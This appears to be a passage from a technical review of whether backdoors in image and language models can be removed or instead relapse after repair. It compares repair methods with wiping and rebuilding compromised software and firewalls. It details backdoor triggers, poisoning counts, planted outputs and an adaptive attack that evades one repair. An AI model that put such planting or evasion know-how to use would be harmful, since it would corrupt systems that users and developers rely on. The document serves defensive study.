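Studies of models that handle both pictures and text begin to connect research on image models with research on language models. Zhu and colleagues attacked CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. The better of two repairs had reduced the average attack success rate from 92.57% to 26.84%, but altered triggers raised it again to 80.46%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports retuning experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about pictures. After pruning repairs, retuning on as few as 50 poisoned examples restored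 a high attack success rate. The experiments compared an unrepaired model with three repaired ones but included no clean model, so it is not clear how quickly 50 examples would have corrupted a model that had never had the backdoor.

Fu and Gao ran the closest match to the image experiments, retuning their repaired language models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate was between 91.7% and 100% for most of the repaired models and 0% for the clean model. The average loss during that pass was 0.399 for a model they had repaired by removing the trigger's main direction from the adapter, and 2.270 for the clean model. The repaired model was therefore already much closer to giving the malicious answer, although it had never given it in the tests after the repair.

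Fu and Gao went on to vary the size of the trace, which the image studies had not done so directly. They removed directions associated with the trigger from the adapter one after another, and after each removal measured how much of the trigger's effect on the adapter remained. They then retuned each version for one pass:

| Directions removed | Trigger effect remaining | Attack success rate after retuning |
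|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% |

The backdoor came back less readily as the trace shrank, as expected if the trace caused the relapse. But each removal also made the adapter smaller overall, which might have been the real reason. To check, Fu and Gao scrambled the directions in the corrupted adapter without changing its size. The head start vanished, and the attack success rate after one pass was 0%. When they added random noise that more than doubled the adapter's size but left the trigger's directions in place, the rate was 100%. The relapse therefore depended on particular directions in the weights, not on how much the adapter had changed the model.

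This is some of the best evidence that a repaired language model can retain a specific trace, but the experiment was small. It used a model with half a billion weights and twelve test requests, so the 8.3% in the table represents a single request. The head start also lasted only one pass, and all the corruption was in an adapter.

Results are more mixed for larger models and less artificial faults. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) corrupted two open-weight language models, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, in two ways. One version learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints toward a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. The other showed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code.

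The team took the questions that each cheating model answered correctly without the hint and measured the share that it changed to the planted wrong answer when the hint was there. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with hints, sound reasoning and correct answers reduced this share, called the exploit rate, from 70.3% to 5.9% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 71.9% to 3.9% in Qwen3-4B. Both results were well below the original models' rates before corruption, which were 26.1% and 19.8%.

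The team then retrained the repaired models on the data that had corrupted them. Fine-tuning was often a shallow repair that this retraining could easily undo, much as in the image studies. Models repaired with He and colleagues' own method, which uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, relapsed least in most settings. But when the fault was cheating in Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than their method against a large amount of bad data. They point out that the hint gave the repair a definite target in the cheating case, whereas nobody could write equally direct corrections for the broad misbehaviour.

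He and colleagues also think a shallow repair is one that covers too few of the situations in which the model could go wrong, whereas Min and colleagues think it is one that moves the weights too short a distance. He and colleagues draw on earlier work which found that standard safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's reply, so a model that is led to begin badly may carry on as it did before the repair. Fine-tuning on more good answers that all start well would not necessarily fix this, so their method makes the model practise recovering from partly written bad answers.

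## The view that a repair can remove the cause

If most repairs fail because they stop too close to the corrupted weights or cover too few situations, a better repair might succeed. On this view, a backdoor is a particular change to the weights, and undoing that change removes the cause. The classifiers repaired with the true trigger support this view, because they relearned the backdoor about as slowly as a clean model. But engineers rarely know the trigger, and even when they do, they still have to remove the backdoor without damaging the rest of the model.

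### Correcting the model from a point nearer the corruption

Min and colleagues' own attempt at a lasting repair is path-aware minimization, which trains on the same reconstructed triggers as BTI but is meant to avoid stopping too early. Ordinary training slows once the model labels the pictures correctly, because the loss is then low, the gradient is small and the weights hardly move.

The team's solution is to measure the loss at a different point. Let *W*₀ be the corrupted weights, *W* the current weights and *D* = *W*₀ − *W* the difference between them. The method looks for the *W* that minimises

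average of L(*W* + ρ × *D* ÷ ‖*D*‖)

over clean pictures and pictures with the reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. Dividing *D* by its length ‖*D*‖ gives a step of length 1 towards the corrupted model, and ρ sets the size of the step. In each round, the program takes this step, calculates the gradient there and applies it to *W* itself. The backdoor works better at the shifted point, so pictures with the trigger still produce errors there, and these errors keep pushing *W* away from the corrupted model.

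In the invented email filter, an ordinary repair could stop once the words "blue lantern" add only 2 to a fraudulent message's score of −3. With ρ set to 2, path-aware minimization would test a filter in which the words add 4. That filter would let the message through, so training would continue until the words added less than 1.

When the attacker had poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack success rate in ResNet-18, a standard image network, averaged 2.24% after this repair and 4.55% after retuning. The table gives averages for this and other settings, over four backdoors for CIFAR-10 and three for the other datasets. The pictures in CIFAR-100 fall into 100 classes.

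| Network and pictures | Path-aware, before retuning | Path-aware, after | BTI, after | Clean model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 92.1% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 89.6% | 3.8% |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 68.1% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6% | 7.5% | 61.2% | 1.4% |

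The gap between the new method and BTI is large, although both rely on the same imperfect reconstruction of the trigger. Min and colleagues also combined BTI's triggers with FT-SAM, which looks for weights that withstand small shifts in general. Those models relapsed to between 92% and 100% after retuning, so the step towards the corrupted model seems to make the difference.

On CIFAR-100, triggers succeeded equally rarely on the repaired and clean models after retuning. On Tiny ImageNet, the most successful trigger, a faint pattern that varies from picture to picture, worked 14.3% of the time on the repaired model, more than five times the clean model's 2.7%. The repair may therefore have left a small trace of the corruption in that case.

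The method also reduces ordinary accuracy, by about two percentage points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and nearly five on Tiny ImageNet. A larger step gives more protection but reduces accuracy more. For the noise backdoor, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the attack success rate after retuning from 33.3% to 0.3%, but it also lowered accuracy after the repair from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different backdoors on CIFAR-10, but an owner who didn't know the type of attack could not do this. They suggest choosing a value that keeps accuracy on clean pictures above a set threshold, such as 92%.

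### Cutting out the directions that carry a backdoor

Path-aware minimization moves the weights further from their corrupted values without identifying which part of the change to the weights carries the backdoor. OrthoPurify, introduced in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, is designed to find that part and subtract it.

The models in this study describe pictures or answer questions about them. Each has an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In the main experiments, the attacker corrupted only the adapter, by training it on 3,000 examples, usually 10% of them poisoned. The trigger made the model write "you have been hacked lol". The six triggers included a patch of noise, a faint Hello Kitty image over the whole picture, a slight warping and an invisible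 coded message. Two attacks inserted the phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

The engineer first subtracts the adapter's original, publicly available weights from the corrupted ones. The result, Δ*W*, is everything the adapter learned in its further training, good and bad. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then splits this change into directions and ranks them by their share of the change.

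The next step is to work out which of these directions come from ordinary training. The engineer trains a fresh copy of the original adapter on 64 clean examples, for only eight steps, and splits that change in the same way. The copy is far from fully trained, but its main directions settle almost at once. Most of the corrupted adapter's main directions lie within 30 degrees of the clean copy's, while a few are more than 70 degrees away. The engineer treats any direction beyond 50 degrees as part of the backdoor and removes it:

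*W* (repaired) = *W* (corrupted) − Δ*W* × *V* × *V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are the suspect directions, and *V*ᵀ is *V* with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying Δ*W* by both gives the part of the change that lies along those directions.

The team tested the repair on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with two tasks and all six triggers. The attack success rate fell from at least 81% to 0% in all 24 combinations. Each test used 512 pictures, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%. The repair took 46 seconds on one graphics processor. By contrast, fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples left the rate above 83% for five of the six triggers when LLaVA was writing captions.

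The team counted only replies that contained the attacker's exact phrase, and scored answer quality only for pictures without the trigger. The few captions they printed for pictures with the trigger look normal, but the zeros don't measure how often the repaired models described such pictures correctly.

The repair usually did little harm to performance on ordinary pictures. LLaVA's captions generally scored a little better afterward, perhaps because the backdoor had been harming them. But the question-answering score of one corrupted LLaVA model fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. The team also applied the repair to clean models, to see whether an owner could use it as a precaution. The clean LLaVA model's question-answering score fell noticeably, from 71.0% to 66.9%.

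The experimenters checked that they had found the right directions by removing others instead. For the patch trigger, removing the three suspect directions reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Removing three random directions from the ten largest left it at 70.7% on average, and removing the three most similar to ordinary training left it at 83.8%.

However, for the warping and the coded message, removing the directions most similar to ordinary training also reduced the attack success rate to 0%, even though the suspect directions stayed in place. The team attributes this to a backdoor needing some of the adapter's ordinary directions to produce its output. If that is right, disabling those directions can stop the backdoor without removing the part specific to it, and we cannot tell from the attack success rate whether that part remains.

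The default setting is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows the method and penalises changes outside the ordinary directions while planting the backdoor. When the team simulated this attack over a range of penalties, the backdoor still worked between 91% and 96% of the time after the standard repair. Removing every direction beyond 20 degrees, rather than 50, brought the rate back to 0%. An owner who didn't know the trigger would have had no sign that the first repair had failed, because the captions for ordinary pictures were still good. The team therefore advises using the lowest threshold that preserves normal performance. This worked in their tests, but they tried the attack with only one model and one trigger.

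### Slower return and no return

The OrthoPurify team retrained repaired LLaVA models on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples and tested them again, for the patch and for one of the triggers that insert the phrase into a normal answer. The attack success rate still rose after OrthoPurify, but much more slowly than after the pruning repairs.

Some return of the corrupted behavior was to be expected, because the original attack had used only about 300 poisoned examples, fewer than the largest retraining set. The relevant comparison is with how a clean model would have responded to the same examples.

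Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 poisoned examples raise the attack success rate to 95% in a pruned model and 40% in a model repaired with OrthoPurify. If the same examples also raise the rate to 40% in a clean model, the attacker had to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, as the team claims. If they raise it to only 5% in the clean model, the repaired model has kept a substantial part of the backdoor. The real experiment did not include a clean model, so it cannot show which of these happened.

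Another of the team's measurements suggests that the repair was incomplete. They compared the total squared size of the change along the suspect directions before and after each repair. The older repairs left at least 93% of it, while OrthoPurify left up to 17%, which may be too little to matter.

The evidence for path-aware minimization is better in this respect, since Min and colleagues retuned clean models in the same way. But they used only small numbers of poisoned pictures, so the backdoor might still return under heavier retraining.

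### Removing a known trigger from a language model

An engineer who has found the trigger can look for the backdoor more directly. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method designed for language models that requires the trigger but not the poisoned data or a clean model.

The engineer gives the model the same requests with and without the trigger and records its internal activity as it replies. At each layer, the engineer averages the activity for each of the two cases, takes the difference between the averages, and adjusts it slightly to get a backdoor direction, *b*. The engineer then changes the weights so that the layer can no longer add to the model's activity along *b*.

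Done naively, this makes the model less safe. The backdoor direction overlaps with directions that the model uses when it refuses harmful requests. In one test on the language model Gemma, simply removing *b* raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix *R*, and looks for new weights *W*′ that meet two conditions:

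*b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0 and *R*ᵀ*W*′ = *R*ᵀ*W*

The first condition means that the layer produces no output along *b*. The second keeps its output along the refusal directions the same as before. To satisfy both, the method makes its correction along *u*, the part of *b* at right angles to all four refusal directions:

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) ÷ ‖*u*‖²

It makes this edit at each layer from 12 to 34 in turn, and also adjusts each layer for the effects of earlier edits. In the same test, the rise in harmful answers was then 5.8 points.

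Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They planted backdoors that made a model produce an insult, refuse to help or insert a secret key into computer code. Each of these three effects had two versions, with triggers called BadNet and Sleeper after earlier attacks. The table gives averages over these six backdoors. Capability loss is the relative fall in scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills, so a negative number is an improvement.

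| Repair | Success rate, Gemma | Success rate, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma | Capability loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the true trigger | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| CROW | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |

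CROW fine-tunes the model so that its activity points in similar directions from one layer to the next. It nearly matched NEEDLE on Gemma but reduced capability much more. NEEDLE did worst against the backdoor that made Qwen refuse to help, which still worked 11.5% of the time with one trigger and 15.5% with the other. This is because NEEDLE is designed to preserve refusals, and this backdoor produces them. The average effect on safety was modest, with harmful answers rising by 4.0 points for Gemma and falling by 3.7 points for Qwen, but individual results ranged from a rise of 9.1 points to a fall of 28.5 points.

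Fine-tuning with the true trigger is the closest equivalent to the repair that lasted so well in image classifiers. It reduced the success rate of the insult and refusal backdoors in Gemma to 0.5% or less, which was usually better than NEEDLE. But the code backdoors still worked 84% and 91.5% of the time, probably because the repair had paired the trigger with good answers to general instructions, while the code backdoors respond to requests for code.

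The main experiments with NEEDLE measured the attack success rate after the repair but did not retrain the repaired models on poisoned examples, so the claim of removal rests on that rate alone. There is reason for caution, because Fu and Gao also stopped a backdoor by removing the trigger's main direction, in their case from an adapter, and five poisoned examples then restored it completely. NEEDLE may do better because it edits many layers, but it does not edit the first eleven, which keep whatever they have learned about recognising the trigger.

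Kim and colleagues edited all 34 layers of Gemma against one of the insult backdoors. The attack success rate fell from 3% to 0%, but the capability loss rose from 0.2% to 4.1%. They therefore recommend editing only the middle and later layers. This is sensible for an owner who wants a useful model that ignores the trigger, but it weakens the claim that the whole backdoor has been removed.

### Comparing altered copies of a model

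BD-VAX, another method from 2026, is meant for engineers who don't know the trigger. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the engineer plants backdoors in copies of a model and compares their weights with those of clean versions. Parts that change in the same way across several backdoored copies are likely the ones that backdoors use. The engineer suppresses those parts in the suspect model, then fine-tunes it.

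The approach depends on different backdoors changing similar parts of a model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this is only sometimes true. After BD-VAX, the average attack success rate was still 37.6% for Gemma and 27.8% for Qwen, and success rates varied widely between backdoors. Ordinary capability did not decline, but the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by 6.5 percentage points for Gemma and 1.4 for Qwen.

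These figures come from a team with a competing method, which had the advantage of knowing the trigger. In their main comparison, the team did not retune the models treated with BD-VAX either. The more basic problem here is that many of the original triggers still worked.

### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) present Locphylax, another method that doesn't require the original trigger, in *Backdoor Collapse*. They based it on an unexpected observation. They planted two more backdoors in a language model that already had one, using the triggers "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both made the model reply "What can I say". Inputs with the attacker's trigger then produced activity in the model's last layer close to that of inputs with the new triggers. The attacker's trigger also began to produce the new reply instead of the old one.

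Locphylax strengthens this effect on purpose. While planting the two known backdoors, the engineer adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on the wanted replies + α × spread

For inputs with a known trigger, the spread measures how far the last-layer activity lies from the average for that trigger and from the average for the other known trigger. Reducing the spread pulls the two known backdoors together, and α keeps the two terms on a similar scale. The engineer then trains the model to give normal answers to inputs containing the known triggers. If the unknown backdoor has been pulled together with the known ones, this training should weaken it too, even though the engineer has never seen its trigger.

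Lin and colleagues tried this on three models with seven to eight billion weights, which they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. The attacker's trigger was the nonsense word "cf", the phrase "Current year 2024" or a passage from Shakespeare. The attack success rates before and after the repair were:

| Model | Word | Phrase | Long passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90.2% → 0.6% | 96.6% → 9.2% | 100% → 7.8% |
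| Llama-3-8B | 88.4% → 7.5% | 100% → 0% | 94.5% → 1.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.0% → 8.3% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 5.0% |

The average after the repair was 4.41%. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, it was 41% for Mistral and about 90% for the other two models. Average accuracy on clean sentences rose slightly in all three, and performance on a general knowledge test did not decline.

The method also worked against backdoors that attackers had planted by reinforcement learning or model editing, leaving attack success rates of at most 8.25%. In another test, the backdoor made the model refuse first and then give the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the attack success rate to 0% in both models tested. This is encouraging because repairs that change only the first words of a reply can miss such behaviour, but the test had just 26 poisoned examples.

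These results are much better than those of *Backdoor in the Loop*, an earlier experiment on a retrieval model, where training away a planted backdoor left the attacker's backdoor in place. The two studies used different models, and Locphylax adds a term that pulls the known backdoors together. Lin and colleagues found that the attacker's backdoor often joined the known ones even without this term, but not reliably enough.

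It is unclear what happens to the old backdoor inside the model. Lin and colleagues disabled Qwen's attention heads, the components that control which earlier words affect the processing of each new one, to find the heads the old backdoor depended on most. Before they planted the new triggers, these heads were in layer 18, and disabling one reduced the attack success rate by about 40%. Afterwards, the most important heads were in layer 4, and disabling one reduced the rate by about 94%. The new backdoors also depended on these layer 4 heads.

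The attacker's trigger had evidently started to work through the same part of the model as the planted ones, which helps explain why one repair could affect all three. The repair may have erased the old connections in layer 18, or the model may have stopped using them. Lin and colleagues describe the effect as overwriting the backdoor's answer, which fits either possibility. Their main experiments establish that the trigger rarely works after the repair, but not how easily an attacker could make it work again, because they did not include further training on poisoned examples.

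## The view that a compromised system should be rebuilt

After a targeted repair such as Locphylax, an owner has a model that behaves well but no sure way to tell what remains in its weights. People who run computer systems have faced the same problem for decades, and they often wipe the compromised machine and reinstall everything from copies they trust. That way they don't have to rely on a search for changes. An intruder with full control could have changed anything, including the programs used to search, so a search that finds nothing proves little.

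Rebuilding depends on sound materials and tools, and a famous 1980s demonstration showed how hard it is to be sure that both can be trusted.

### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the instructions that a machine runs. The compiler is itself a program, and its developers usually compile each new version with the previous one.

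Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, saw that this habit lets an attacker hide malicious code. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he described a compiler he had altered in two ways. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret way in. When it compiled a compiler, it added both alterations to the new one.

The second alteration lets the attacker remove the evidence from the source code. He compiles the altered compiler source once, keeps the corrupted executable and restores the original source code. Anyone who later compiles that source code with the corrupted executable gets another corrupted compiler, which will corrupt the next one. An engineer could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong, because the malicious instructions now exist only in the executable.

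In Thompson's attack, each new compiler is built from clean source code, but the compromised compiler that builds it puts the corruption back. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He added that he could have attacked a lower layer, even hardware microcode, and that such faults are harder to detect at lower layers.

### Wheeler's check with a second compiler

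The attack has a weakness, which is that it has to be present in whatever compiler the engineer uses. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, turned this into a practical test. The engineer needs the suspect compiler's executable, its source code and a second compiler from an independent origin. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built from its own source by a copy of itself, the test has three steps:

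1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. Call the result B.
2. Compile the same source code again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

B will not match the suspect executable, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions. But B was built from the clean source, so it should behave as that source specifies. If the suspect is clean, it should too, and both compilers should produce identical output from the same text. C should therefore match a clean suspect exactly. If the suspect contains Thompson's alterations, it has instructions that C lacks, and the comparison fails.

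The independent compiler can be slow, since the engineer uses it only once. It could even contain other malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this job. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on a small C compiler, Lisp compilers and GCC, a large compiler widely used by professionals.

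Wheeler concludes that if C is identical to the suspect executable and certain assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to its supposed source code. One assumption is that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. A match does not show that the executable is safe, because if someone has written a back door openly into the source, both executables will contain it and still match. Someone still has to read the source, which is laborious for a large program but possible.

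### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance is less absolute than the slogan "wipe and reinstall". The current US document, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), follows the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Both are from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve and leaves the methods open.

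Under the framework, the organisation should contain an incident and then eradicate it. The guidance on recovery is more specific. Before restoring anything, the organisation should verify the integrity of its backups and other materials. After restoring a system, it should verify the result and confirm that the system is working normally. The framework's examples include checking the restored system for signs of compromise and confirming that the root cause has been fixed, both before the system goes back into use.

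The earlier NIST guide, which this one replaced, described recovery measures ranging from replacing individual files with clean versions to rebuilding whole systems from scratch. Neither edition requires a rebuild every time. The two integrity checks apply whichever method the organisation chooses, because the system can be compromised again if a backup used in a rebuild is contaminated or a repair misses a file.

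### Three compromises that outlasted a patch

A patch closes the flaw through which an intruder came in. It may do nothing about what the intruder left inside.

In May 2023 the security company Barracuda discovered that intruders were exploiting a flaw in its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that screens incoming mail. It patched every appliance worldwide on 20 May, one day after identifying the flaw, and sent out a second patch on 21 May to contain the intrusions (Barracuda, 2023). But the attacks went back to October 2022, and the intruders had installed programs that kept their access open, scanned mail and collected passwords. TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately* reported that the company told customers on 6 June to replace affected appliances immediately, whichever patch they had.

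According to CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023), the intruders also reacted to the repairs by adding another back door to a very small number of appliances they already controlled, to try to keep their access.

The FBI and Barracuda disagreed about how well the patches had worked. In *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023), the FBI called them ineffective and said that affected appliances were still vulnerable to the same attack. Barracuda's security chief told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, that the first patch had fully fixed the flaw and that replacement was a precaution. The company and Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the intrusions, had seen no successful use of the flaw since 20 May.

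The disagreement about reinfection makes little difference to the advice, because a program already inside the appliance can run without the flaw. The FBI also warned that the intruders had covered their tracks, so a scan of the appliance alone could easily miss them. Logs kept on another machine are better evidence than the compromised appliance's own reports. The FBI told owners to search their network logs for connections to the intruders' known addresses, and to revoke every password and certificate that had been on the appliance.

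Fortinet's case, from April 2025, was milder. Intruders had used three known flaws to enter the company's FortiGate firewalls and left a link in the file system. Mankowski (2025) explains in *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access* that the link survived later patches. The intruders could still use it to read files on the device, possibly including its settings, but not change them. Fortinet found the link during an investigation and used data from customers' devices to identify and warn those affected.

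Here the remedy was a targeted repair. techpartner.news' *Threat actor exploits known vulnerability in Fortinet devices* reported that the company had issued signatures that let its security software detect and delete the link. CISA's *Fortinet Releases Advisory on New Post-Exploitation Technique for Known Vulnerabilities* (2025), a notice from the US government's cybersecurity agency, directed administrators to install new software versions that would remove the file and prevent another compromise. It also told them to review the device's settings and reset any passwords the intruders might have read. Nobody told all owners to replace their firewalls. Fortinet knew exactly what the intruders had left and where, which someone repairing a model usually does not know.

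The third case shows how a check can fail when it examines the wrong part of a system. In September 2025, CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* required US federal agencies to examine their Cisco firewalls. Intruders had altered the read-only memory of some devices, which holds the first instructions a machine runs, and the alteration survived restarts and software upgrades. Each agency had to send CISA a copy of the memory of every public-facing hardware firewall in the affected ASA line. If the copy revealed a compromise, the agency had to disconnect the device but leave it switched on. Otherwise, the agency could install Cisco's updates and keep using the device, unless the model was too old for support.

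The directive also covered Cisco's newer Firepower devices, which verify their own start-up software. CISA noted that this check would detect the alteration it had found, so agencies had to update these devices but did not have to send in memory copies from all of them.

In April 2026 CISA disclosed a different implant, named FIRESTARTER, that affected Firepower devices. According to the news site MeriTalk, the agency found it while monitoring federal firewalls. Cisco located the implant in the base operating system, beneath the firewall software, and confirmed that it survived an upgrade to the fixed versions of September 2025. Intruders who had entered before the upgrade could return afterwards without using the original flaws again, which corresponds to what this report calls reactivation in models. CISA warned agencies that they were still susceptible even if they had completed the required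 updates.

Cisco strongly recommended reimaging the device (erasing it and reinstalling its software) and upgrading to a newly fixed version. If a compromise was confirmed, Cisco said owners should distrust all the device's settings and generate new keys and certificates. Pulling out the power cord, unlike an ordinary restart, would also remove the implant, but Cisco advised against relying on this because it could corrupt the disk.

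Cisco's test for the implant checked for one particular running process. The company cautioned that the process might have a different name in other versions of the implant, and that a legitimate process with the same name sometimes got stuck and caused a false alarm. Testing a repaired model with a known trigger can similarly miss remaining corruption, because the attacker may have used a different trigger.

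Vendors and governments publish notices like these when something has gone badly wrong, so we can't use the three cases to estimate how often an intruder remains after a patch. But they show why security engineers distrust a system that merely appears to be working again.

### Retraining without the bad data

For an AI model, the equivalent of reinstalling is training a new one without the bad examples. If the developer has removed them all, the new model has no trace of that corruption to reactivate.

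How hard it is to rebuild a system depends on when the corruption got in. Developers normally build on a finished base model, and the weights saved before the bad training serve as a backup. Fu and Gao's poisoned adapter would be easy to replace. Its owner could discard it, return to the original weights and train a new adapter on the thousand harmless instructions. This would take about as much computing as the first adapter did, and the owner would lose nothing of value. The same approach would work for most laboratory examples of emergent misalignment, where the researchers still have the original model.

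A backup doesn't help if the corruption entered during the model's first training, because every later copy contains it. The developer must then repeat that training, which is the longest and most expensive stage. This takes hours for a small image classifier, but it can occupy thousands of processors for months for a leading language model. Owners who don't have the training data cannot repeat it.

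Developers who do have the data must still find the bad examples in it. A filter that caught nine in ten of Fu and Gao's 50 poisoned examples would leave five, and retuning their clean model on that many was enough to corrupt it. Five bad examples would have less influence if mixed with a thousand good ones, so a partly filtered rebuild might turn out clean, but the developer could not assume that it would.

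### Training in parts that can be redone

If retraining is too expensive mainly because all of it must be redone, a developer could set up the original training so that only part ever needs repeating. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), in *Machine Unlearning*. They designed it mainly to handle requests to delete personal data, but it works the same way for a poisoned example.

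The developer divides the training data into separate groups, or shards, and trains one small model on each shard only. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice. The system classifies an input by taking a vote among all the models.

Suppose there are 20 shards of five slices each, and a bad example turns up in the third slice of one shard. The other 19 models were not trained on it and can stay as they are. The affected model goes back to the copy saved after its second slice and repeats the remaining stages. Each stage of training covers all the slices added so far, so if every stage makes the same number of passes, the five stages take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of computation. Repeating the last three takes 12 of the 15 units, which is 80% of that model's training but only 4% of the training for the whole system.

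The measured savings were smaller, because Bourtoule and colleagues had to handle several deletion requests and keep the system accurate. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, it was 1.36 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

Poisoning is a harder case than a deletion request, because an attacker usually plants many examples. If *k* bad examples fall at random among *S* shards, the average number of shards that contain at least one is

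affected shards = *S* × [1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*]

If 50 bad examples are spread at random across 20 shards of training data, an average of 18.5 shards will contain at least one, so the developer would have to retrain almost everything. Min and colleagues used about 2,500 poisoned pictures in their attack on CIFAR-10, which would put roughly 125 in each shard.

SISA would do much better if the developer grouped the data by where it came from. One dishonest supplier could then corrupt only one model out of 20, and the other 19 would outvote it even before anyone noticed the corruption. Bourtoule and colleagues consider a similar arrangement that puts the examples people are most likely to want deleted into the same shards.

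Under SISA, a model trained on a twentieth of the data is weaker than one trained on all of it, and the gap is largest on difficult tasks. Bourtoule and colleagues narrowed the gap on ImageNet by starting every model from weights already trained on other data. But corruption in those shared weights would reach every model, and retraining a model from the same weights would not remove it. Language models nearly always start from shared weights of this kind. They also write long answers, which are harder to combine by voting than a choice among a few labels. Developers have to set up SISA before the first training run, so it can't help someone who already has a corrupted model.

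### Distilling a repaired model into a new network

Distillation is a middle option between a repair and a full rebuild. The developer first repairs the model, then trains a new network to imitate its outputs. The new network starts from random weights and never sees the bad data, so it can pick up only behavior that still appears in the repaired model's outputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this leaves unwanted abilities behind. The unwanted ability was Korean in one model, which also knew English, and multiplication and division in another, which could also add and subtract. For comparison, they trained clean models that never saw the unwanted material.

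Researchers tested a repair more thorough than any developer could manage in practice. They trained a model that had the unwanted ability to copy the outputs of a clean model. It learned to behave very much like the clean model, but a little retraining on the unwanted material quickly brought the ability back. A network that started with random weights and was trained on the same outputs learned the unwanted ability much more slowly. Both networks had the same teacher, so the difference came from their starting weights.

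This supports a central claim of the rebuild view, that a fresh start can remove what a close imitation of clean behaviour leaves in place. But training a whole network from random weights costs a great deal. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed a partial version called UNDO, which damages the repaired model instead of discarding it:

*W* (damaged) = (1 − α) × *W* (repaired) + α × noise

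The noise consists of random weights of the kind used to start a new network, multiplied by a chosen scale. The value of α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The developer then trains the damaged network to imitate the repaired one until it works properly again. A larger α removes more of what the repair may have missed, but the network needs more training to recover.

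At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing that retraining needed. It reduced human work much more, because only 0.01% of the original training data had to be labeled as wanted or unwanted, whereas perfect filtering requires labeling all of it. UNDO also made unlearning more durable on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

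These are good results for unwanted knowledge, but the main comparisons used small models and artificial tasks, and the experiments did not cover backdoors or emergent misalignment. Distillation on clean data usually removes an ordinary backdoor, but not one that responds to patterns in ordinary pictures, like the one in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. Distillation can make a good repair last longer, but it cannot correct a bad one, because the new network learns whatever the repaired model still does with the inputs it receives.

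### How far the comparison with software holds

A firewall's owner can compare its software with the manufacturer's copy. The software should be identical on every device of the same model and version, so even a single changed bit is a warning. Model owners can check the same way that nobody has altered the weights since their release. They cannot check the training this way, because two honest training runs on the same data usually produce different weights. Each run starts from different random numbers and takes the examples in a different order, and even the order in which processors add numbers can change the result slightly.

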